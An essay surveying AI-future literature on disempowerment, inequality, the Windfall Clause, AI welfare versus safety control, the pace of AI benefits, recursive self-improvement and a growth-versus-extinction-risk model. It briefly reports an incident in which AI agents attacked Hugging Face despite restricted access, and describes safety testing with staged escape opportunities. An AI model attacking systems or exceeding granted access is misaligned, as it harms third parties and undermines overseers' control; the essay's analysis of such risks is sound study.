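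If everyone had an AI representative that looked after their interests and warned them before they signed anything away, they would be protected from ignorance and trickery, but they would still need enforceable rights or property of their own. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely work for them, but other humans care only about their own growth and security. An honest advocate can explain what is happening to the forest, but that doesn't give the monkeys anything to bargain with.

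Protection from trickery would be valuable. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such systems existed, a signature or a vote would no longer show that someone had really agreed. The researchers suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. The law already gives children extra protection of this kind, and adults might someday need it too.

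Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that already exist, and this part of their argument is strong. The argument is weaker as a forecast of permanent, worldwide disempowerment, because that would require every country to fail to correct the problem in time.

### Who gets the income

Most people live on wages, so full automation would threaten their incomes even if nobody seized power. Suppose a machine can do all of a bookkeeper's work for $3 an hour, including its purchase price and electricity. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper much more than $3 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Some people would still earn more where customers want a human to do the work, as they may with live music or handmade furniture.

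The path to that point could be deceptive, because wages may rise before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simplest first. Automation can raise wages while some tasks still need people, because it makes their remaining work more valuable. A surgeon whose paperwork is automated, for example, can perform more operations. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but if the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages may fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates new uses for them.

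A decade of rising wages would therefore not show that workers were safe, since both paths can begin that way. Even after full automation, wages could keep growing if AI sped up technological progress enough, because an hour's pay would buy more. But workers would earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

Income from capital, such as shares and property, would then matter far more than it does now, and people own very unequal amounts of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality could then grow without limit. Until now, an extra machine has usually needed someone to run it. As owners accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and each further machine earned less. If machines can run themselves, this process no longer holds inequality back.

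If capital earns 10% a year, a family with $1 million that reinvests 60% of its return and spends the rest will see its wealth grow by 6% a year. After 50 years it will have about $18 million. A family with $10,000 that spends its whole return on living costs will still have $10,000. The richer family starts with 100 times as much as the other and ends with about 1,800 times as much, even though neither made a mistake or got lucky.

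Trammell and Patel think that only heavy, progressive taxes on capital would stop this, and that countries would have to cooperate because capital can move abroad. Their conclusion holds only if returns stay high and rich families keep saving for generations. But heirs may squander or give away their fortunes, and a shortage of land or energy could send the gains to whoever owns those instead, which would do little for people who own nothing.

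Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, thinks it is a mistake to treat distribution as something to correct after the technology arrives. Who owns a system and who has access to it affect its value to people from the start. The same AI doctor does much more good in a public clinic than under a monopolist who charges as much as patients can pay.

Extreme inequality might still leave everybody well off. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay every person $40,000 a year. That growth requires about six doublings, which would take around 210 years at the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, or six years if superintelligence made the economy double every year. They argue that in such a world, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more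 than whether they are very generous or only slightly generous. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

It is easiest to get companies to agree to share part of their profits from AI before anyone knows which of them will succeed. A company with a one-in-ten chance of earning trillions can promise part of them at little cost today, and most people would trade a small chance of a vast fortune for a guaranteed modest one. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues applied this idea in 2020 when they proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by a company to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large compared with the whole world's output.

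Suppose a company owes nothing under the clause on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10% of output. World output is $120 trillion, and one company makes a profit of $6 trillion, which is 5% of world output.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
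| $1.2 trillion to $6 trillion | 20% | $960 billion |

The company pays about $971 billion, or 16% of its profit. That is about $120 for each of eight billion people, which would matter a great deal to the very poor but would not replace anyone's wages. If the economy were 60 times larger and the proportions stayed the same, the payment would be about $7,000 per person.

The clause costs an ordinary company nothing, which is why one might sign. But a company could keep its profits low by reinvesting everything, and so grow more powerful while owing nothing. Competition might also keep profits low by passing the gains on to customers, although there would then be less need for the clause. And a company that earned a twentieth of the world's income might be too powerful for any court to make it pay.

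Taxes and state incomes have a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state, so people who once depended on employers would depend on whoever ran the government. Workers can leave a bad employer for another, but people cannot easily give up state payments if they have no other income. Giving people shares in companies might be safer than sending them monthly payments, because a government would have to seize the shares rather than just stop paying. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could seize them. A fair distribution of income is therefore unlikely to last without some distribution of power.

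### What people do with the future

A world could avoid both tyranny and poverty and still miss most of what it could have achieved. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that people who care about the long run focus too much on survival and too little on how good the future will be if humanity survives.

In their basic model, the expected value of the future is S × F, where S is the chance that humanity survives and F is the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. Extinction counts as zero. In their example S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Increasing F to 100% while leaving S at 80% would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

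The ratio is very sensitive to F.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Loss from extinction risk | Loss from shortfall in value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The two losses are equal when S and F are equal. Anyone who thinks survivors would build a world nearly as good as possible should therefore still put survival first.

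MacAskill and Moorhouse give two main reasons why F could be low. The first is that past societies accepted slavery while thinking well of themselves, and ours may be making equally serious mistakes, perhaps in how it treats farm animals. A future that looked wonderful to its inhabitants could contain a similar error on a far larger scale. The second is that the factors that make a future good may multiply rather than add. Suppose there are five, such as freedom, the treatment of animals and the use of distant galaxies, and humanity does 60% as well as it could on each. The future would be worth 60% of the best possible if the factors add, but only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, if they multiply.

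Much depends on which is correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out. Multiplying makes sense when one failure spoils everything else, as it would if nearly all future minds were miserable. It makes less sense to someone who thinks a happy life on one planet keeps its full value whatever people do with other galaxies. On that view, a world where everyone lives long and well has already achieved most of what matters.

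The figure of 36 also compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. In the example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising F by one percentage point adds 0.008, eight times as much. If a year's work could cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, work on the quality of the future would only have to raise F from 10% to 10.25% to be equally useful. But researchers have at least some idea of how to test whether a system deceives its users. They have much less idea of how to make the distant future a quarter of a percentage point better, or how to tell whether they have succeeded.

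People can also improve a disappointing future later, but they can't undo extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could make early choices last. A constitution enforced by machines that never age or change their goals might last longer than any government in history. If so, the first decades after superintelligence could matter far more than most, and keeping decisions reversible would be valuable even to people who don't know what the best future is.

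Distributing power widely also helps with this. Suppose one group wants to preserve untouched nature and another wants to fill the universe with happy minds. They could divide up the billions of available galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. A dictator would have no reason to make this bargain, so humanity would get whatever that one person happened to value. Preventing coups is therefore one of the clearer ways to improve F, and it doesn't require settling moral philosophy first.

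Most of this argument is much less persuasive on the person-affecting view. A future with a tenth of the possible value could still give everyone now alive centuries of good health, and they might reasonably be satisfied with it. *Better Futures* addresses people who take the impersonal view, and it should trouble those who use that view to justify devoting all resources to survival.

### Whether controlled AI systems could be wronged

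If some AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, controlling them might harm them. In a 2025 paper, the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension. Safety researchers confine systems, read their internal states, deceive them with staged tests, retrain them and delete them. A tester might let an agent believe it has found a real chance to escape, to see whether it tries. Doing these things to a person would require an extremely good justification.

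Nobody knows whether any AI system is sentient. A system trained on human writing may describe suffering whether or not it feels any, and its developers can train it to stop doing so. Bostrom and colleagues add that a digital mind would have no face or voice to evoke sympathy, and that developers could create such minds by accident. Training often involves running many versions of a system against one another and discarding most of them. Because software is easy to copy, a mistake could affect an enormous number of copies. In expectation, a 1% chance that a billion running copies can suffer matters as much as ten million copies that certainly can.

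Developers would make the opposite mistake if they stopped monitoring or correcting systems that feel nothing, which would increase the danger to people for no benefit. Even a sentient system could be dangerous enough to justify control, just as governments may quarantine an infectious patient who has done nothing wrong. But governments owe the patient decent conditions and release once the danger has passed. Similarly, developers who control possibly sentient systems would have a duty to avoid needless suffering and to look for less restrictive methods.

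Some measures would serve both aims. Developers could store retired systems instead of deleting them, so that a later generation could correct a mistake. Better still, they could build systems that want to do the work people give them, which would leave less need for force. Bostrom and colleagues think an AI as intelligent as a person might have no interest in avoiding what would be slavery for a human. Some people will find deliberately creating contented servants more disturbing than confinement. But choosing a new system's desires, unlike retraining a system that already has its own, at least doesn't override anyone's wishes.

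Protecting the welfare of digital minds would also raise the question of power again. Today, parents can have as many children as they like, and the state helps children whose parents can't support them. That arrangement would collapse if a parent could make a million digital children in an afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a digital mind to set aside enough money for it to live well.

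Voting is harder to arrange. If digital persons could vote, a society would have to deny some of them an equal vote, limit how many of them could be created, or let elections go to whoever could afford the most copies. It could, for example, divide a person's vote among her copies, so that if she made three, she and each copy would have a quarter of a vote. Nobody could then win an election by making copies, but a digital citizen's vote would count for less than her neighbor's even though she had done nothing wrong.

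## How large the benefits would be and how soon they would come

Arguments about delay usually assume that advanced AI would bring large benefits soon after it arrived. Two essays that examine this assumption reach very different conclusions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expect large effects, comparing AI to electricity, and disagree with Amodei mostly about speed.

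### Where more intelligence would help

Amodei counts his timeline from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. He imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers of AI.

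Amodei thinks more intelligence helps little when a task is short of something else it needs, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that is short of planes. Experiments on cells can go no faster than the cells grow. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and chaotic systems stay unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. Laws and habits can hold back technologies that work, as they did with nuclear power. AI could loosen some of these limits over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

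Amodei thinks a lack of insight is often what limits progress in biology. He guesses that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many could happen at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. He is very skeptical that it could bring a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

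This argument is weakest where it infers a tenfold speedup from CRISPR. An idea that looks obvious now once competed with many others that looked just as promising, and somebody had to test them to find out which ones failed. If each good idea comes with 50 bad ones, the number of laboratories may matter more than the number of geniuses. Amodei replies that AI would run the experiments and invent better methods as well as analyze the data. That would help, but somebody would still have to build the laboratories.

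His predictions for particular diseases also go further than the trends he cites. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks AI could cut them by 95% or more. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, and slowing ageing is a different problem. Even a lifespan of 150 is far short of the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes.

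### Why clinical trials take so long

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and such drugs do need much larger trials. Suppose half of patients with a disease die within a year. If a drug lowers this to 45%, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. If the drug lowers it to 20%, they need about 36 per group. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks it could become normal for very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

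But small trials miss rare harms. If a drug badly injures one patient in a thousand, a group of 36 has less than a 4% chance of including one such case. The COVID vaccines were quick to test partly because tens of thousands of people volunteered during a pandemic, when infections came fast. A drug that prevents dementia might need years of follow-up even if it works perfectly. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models and reliable biological markers of ageing would shorten the wait.

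He is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies depend on institutions and on what people will accept. He thinks roughly half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. That timeline is optimistic even on his own numbers. If income starts at $2,000 a person and the population grows by about 2.5% a year, the region would reach roughly $4,400 a person after five years and $9,700 after ten, compared with about $13,000 in China today.

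Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without explaining why it should stop there. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. When he called for a slower pace in September 2026, he still forecast cures within five to ten years, but he now counted those years from that date.

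### Why powerful technologies spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish steps in technological progress that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and individuals and firms decide to use them. The largest gains come last, when organizations rearrange their work around the new technology. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't bring equally fast reorganization.

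*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main precedent. Early on, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory around the flow of work. In a World Bank talk, Narayanan, a co-author of the paper, adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. If a model answers 95% of a lawyer's questions correctly, the lawyer still has to find the 5% it got wrong.

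Adoption can also look faster than it is. The 2025 essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, the economy would gain less than 1%. Adoption is more limited in dangerous settings, because a hospital or an airline can't learn by letting a new system fail. The survey figures are out of date, since people use AI much more in 2026, but trying a tool is still different from reorganizing work around it.

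Narayanan and Kapoor don't think slow diffusion requires weak AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers against taking disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their thesis. By the same reasoning, the impressive models of 2026 don't refute it.

### Ordinary control, and resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI without a technical breakthrough. They distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can limit what a capable system is allowed to do. Engineers already control machines stronger or faster than themselves by restricting access, monitoring behavior, adding automatic cutoffs and auditing the results. As AI takes over more tasks, supervising it would become a larger part of people's jobs. Companies would have a reason to supervise it well because customers don't want systems that cause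 expensive accidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI was already restricting their access. This counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because an ordinary safeguard failed at a company with strong reasons to maintain it. But people noticed the attack, contained it and tightened the safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to improve. Their approach depends on failures being small enough for people to learn from them.

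They are more worried about drastic remedies. Nonproliferation policies would limit who can build or obtain dangerous AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody steals a model or learns to train one cheaply, the protection is gone. They prefer resilience, which spreads defenses across society. Against AI-designed viruses, for example, governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, improve ventilation in public buildings and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. If three independent defenses each stopped half of all attacks, one attack in eight would get through, and no single failure would expose everyone.

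They also think restrictions designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, by concentrating it in a few companies and leaving defenders with worse tools. They admit that resilience is hard for governments because it requires competent policymaking across many agencies, while a rule for a handful of AI companies is easier to justify. But they warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

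Resilience works well against dangers that come one at a time and leave survivors to rebuild. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence that could defeat every defense at once. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so they give this possibility little weight. Someone who thinks it has even a few percent chance of happening would want some restrictions as well, and could still want the vaccines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reason. It holds that AI is so abnormal that slowing the growth of defenses would be especially dangerous.

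In his latest statements, Narayanan still gives a timescale of decades. He said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that many things have to go right between a more capable model and a changed economy. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says his framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects such a break within two to ten years, when AI starts improving itself fast enough to make past experience a poor guide. Both sides therefore accept that much depends on whether AI can speed up research, including research on AI.

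### What one slow task does to an economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2025), starts with a simple model of how automation affects growth. If machines do a fraction α of all tasks and technology improves at a rate g, income per person grows at g/(1 − α) a year. With g at 1.33%, growth is 2% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.7% when they do half, and 13% when they do nine-tenths. This doesn't fit US history, because average income has kept growing at about 2% a year since 1880 even though Americans have automated an enormous amount of work in that time.

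Jones's explanation is that tasks depend on one another, like links in a chain. Having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and y₁ to y₁₀ are the amounts of each that it gets done, all starting at 1. For a moderate degree of dependence (an elasticity of substitution of one half), his formula becomes

output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀).

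If AI speeds up nine tasks and the tenth stays slow, the gains soon level off.

| Speed of nine tasks | Speed of the tenth | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | unchanged | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | unchanged | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | unchanged | 9.9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 53 times |

Raising the speedup on the fast tasks from 100 times to 1,000 times adds less than a tenth to output, while making the slow task ten times faster multiplies output almost sixfold. An economy can speed up the slow task by moving people to it. In Jones's model, this movement of workers produces steady growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth is 2% a year, and if AI doubles that pace, growth rises to 4%. But extra workers don't speed up every task. For example, a two-year drug trial still takes two years with ten times as many nurses.

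Research works differently because an idea, once found, can raise output everywhere. If some research tasks still need people, those tasks hold back the rest, as in the table. If machines can do all of them, more machines produce more ideas, which make the economy richer, which pays for more machines. Jones shows that growth could then accelerate without limit if past discoveries make new ones easier to find. Jones himself expects a milder effect. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and he allows that AI may just be the latest great idea that keeps growth at 2%. Still, he thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

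### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this feedback would have to be within AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if each round of improvement produces a proportionally larger one.

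They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past data, they estimate that the process sustains itself if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey about a different recent model, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

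Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Revenue from AI also pays for more chips and data, which could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone did not. This evidence suggests the break Narayanan treats as an exception has not happened, but nobody can rule it out for the next few years.

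Such an acceleration could also be short. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI perfects only one, the total cost falls by at most half. The acceleration could be narrow too, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. A system might therefore get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a hospital. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in their *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

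### Why the estimates differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates that AI can affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying these numbers gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

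Each of these numbers is based on the AI available at the time. If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms automated 80% of those, and automation halved the cost of each, the gain would be 20% over the decade, or about 1.8% a year. That would nearly double American growth. A much larger gain would require something Acemoglu leaves out, such as new products or faster research.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) includes much more feedback. In the model, investors pay for chips and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. GATE makes two assumptions that Acemoglu does not: that enough computation will eventually automate nearly all work, and that firms will put the systems to use fairly quickly.

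Ruan attributes the spread of estimates to differing assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how much tasks depend on one another, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganize, and whether AI speeds up innovation. The last probably matters most, because a model without faster research gives only a one-time gain, however generous its other assumptions, while a model that automates all research can give almost any growth rate. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a sensible forecast for the systems he had in mind, but is of little use for predicting the effects of superintelligence. GATE describes what could follow if machines became able to do nearly everything, but whether they will is disputed.

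### What AI has delivered so far

Medicine is a good test of Amodei's optimism because drugs must be shown to work in patients. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI helped choose the protein it targets, and generative AI helped design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a randomized trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), in which 71 patients in China received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the placebo group.

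This result is encouraging, but the trial was very small, with only 17 or 18 patients in each group, and its main purpose was to check safety. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug keeps people alive. Early results like this can fail to hold up. Another company, Recursion, saw promising trends on scans in an early trial of REC-994, its drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up failed to confirm them.

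Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule. The trials in people have already taken longer and are unfinished. If AI had cut those 18 months to one day, the drug could reach patients about a year and a half sooner, but the trials would take as long as before.

Mathematics has no such wait, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language within minutes or hours. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since a valid proof can be of the wrong theorem. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier fields. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about how well AI reasons, but weak evidence that cures will come as quickly.

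Software lies in between, because a program can pass its tests and still be of little use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Both figures need caution, because lines of code measure activity and people misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 experiment in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are much better, but the experiment shows why self-reports are weak evidence.

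Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit predictions of an imminent economic explosion.

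Three years of small effects don't settle how large the benefits of AI will be, because the benefits of a new technology often show up late. Firms first spend money on retraining and reorganization, which statistics record poorly, and only later produce more. Some benefits may never appear in economic statistics. If a free chatbot saves someone a visit to a lawyer, that person is better off even though measured output falls. Small effects so far would also be unsurprising if AI were about to transform research, since the systems that matter most would be new.

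### What the remaining benefits are waiting for

AlphaFold and rentosertib came from systems built for science, with people directing the work. Amodei's prediction requires much more than such systems, because he expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including choosing which questions to ask. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which is a single well-defined problem, though Amodei treats it as a proof of principle for this broader work. The gains in software come mainly from general agents, which are also the kind of system that carries out attacks and goes beyond its instructions.

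| Benefit | Main source so far | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted protein shapes | Narrow systems | Already in use, though researchers still check important results in the laboratory |
| New drugs | Narrow systems directed by people | Larger and longer trials, then approval |
| Faster software development | General models and agents | Testing, review and products that people want |
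| Higher productivity in most firms | General models, with small effects so far | Reorganization and training |
| Cures for most major diseases | None yet | New discoveries, laboratories and trials |
| Growth of 10% or more a year | None yet | Automated research, robots, energy and data centers |

Construction is already a limit. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even if an AI system could design a better power station, the station would still need a site, a permit and several years of construction.

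Even if trials and construction take years, slowing AI would still delay the benefits when there is enough capacity to test and build everything AI designs. If every drug needs three years of trials and there is room to test them all, a discovery that comes a year later means a cure that comes a year later. Slowing AI matters less when capacity is short. Suppose AI designs 100 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 20. After five years, 400 drugs are waiting, enough for 20 more years of testing, so a pause in designing new ones would delay few cures.

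Governments could shorten such a queue without more capable AI, by adding trial sites and speeding up reviews. A more capable system might also help by picking the best 20 drugs, or by predicting their effects so well that most trials became unnecessary. Amodei expects some of that. So far, though, drugs that AI helped design have had to go through the same trials as any others.

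## How much risk of extinction the benefits would justify

If AI brought growth of 10% a year, or cures for most major diseases, people would still have to decide how much risk of extinction those gains were worth. Bostrom's 97% threshold counts only years of life. The economist Charles Jones also counts wealth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), starting from the price people already put on small risks of death. He worked out the model in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

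### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person (what the average person spends on goods and services) grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Once it is off, growth and risk both stop, and if people survive, they keep the living standards they have reached. Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the only decision is how many years, T, to run the AI.

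Let u(c) be the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, with death counting as zero. If consumption starts at c₀, people should choose T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is how good life is for the survivors.

To compare extra growth with extra danger, Jones needs the price of a year of life in terms of consumption, which is

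v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the value of one more dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, the value of a statistical life is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and brings an expected loss of δ × v(c). People should therefore keep the AI running until

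v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. If v starts at 6, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop taking the risk when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with γ, called curvature or risk aversion. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

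| Curvature (γ) | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, whether it takes a person from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $40 million to $80 million. If today's consumption counts as 1, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. For v to reach 10, consumption must rise 55-fold, whereas American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold rise takes 40 years at 10% growth, and with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about two in three.

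With a curvature of 2, v is 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, after four and a half years. By then people are rich enough that another year of 10% growth isn't worth a 1% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best running time is zero, even with log utility. The expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. Running the AI is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, so two experts who put the risk at 1% and 2% would give opposite advice.

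The case for the one-in-three gamble is also weaker than it sounds, because running the AI for 40 years raises the expected value of life by only 12%, from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years gives nearly four-fifths of that gain with a total extinction risk of 18%.

Log utility also has the strange implication that a safer machine would raise the total risk of extinction, because people would run it for much longer. If engineers halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, the best running time would rise to 140 years, and the total risk would go up from 33% to 50%. With a curvature of 2, the same improvement raises the total risk only from about 4% to 5%.

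### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

When curvature is above 1, no amount of money can raise the value of a year of life above a certain limit. The table sets the value of a year today at 6.

| Consumption | Log utility | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 times | 10.00 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
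| Infinite | infinite | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With a curvature of 2, infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, and half of that improvement comes from the first doubling of wealth. Someone who already owns many homes gains almost nothing from another, and still has only one life in which to enjoy them.

One objection is that the ceiling may rise. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* mentions an argument by Trammell that money can buy more as people invent new products. The richest person a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI invented things as valuable as antibiotics, a model based on today's goods would understate the benefits.

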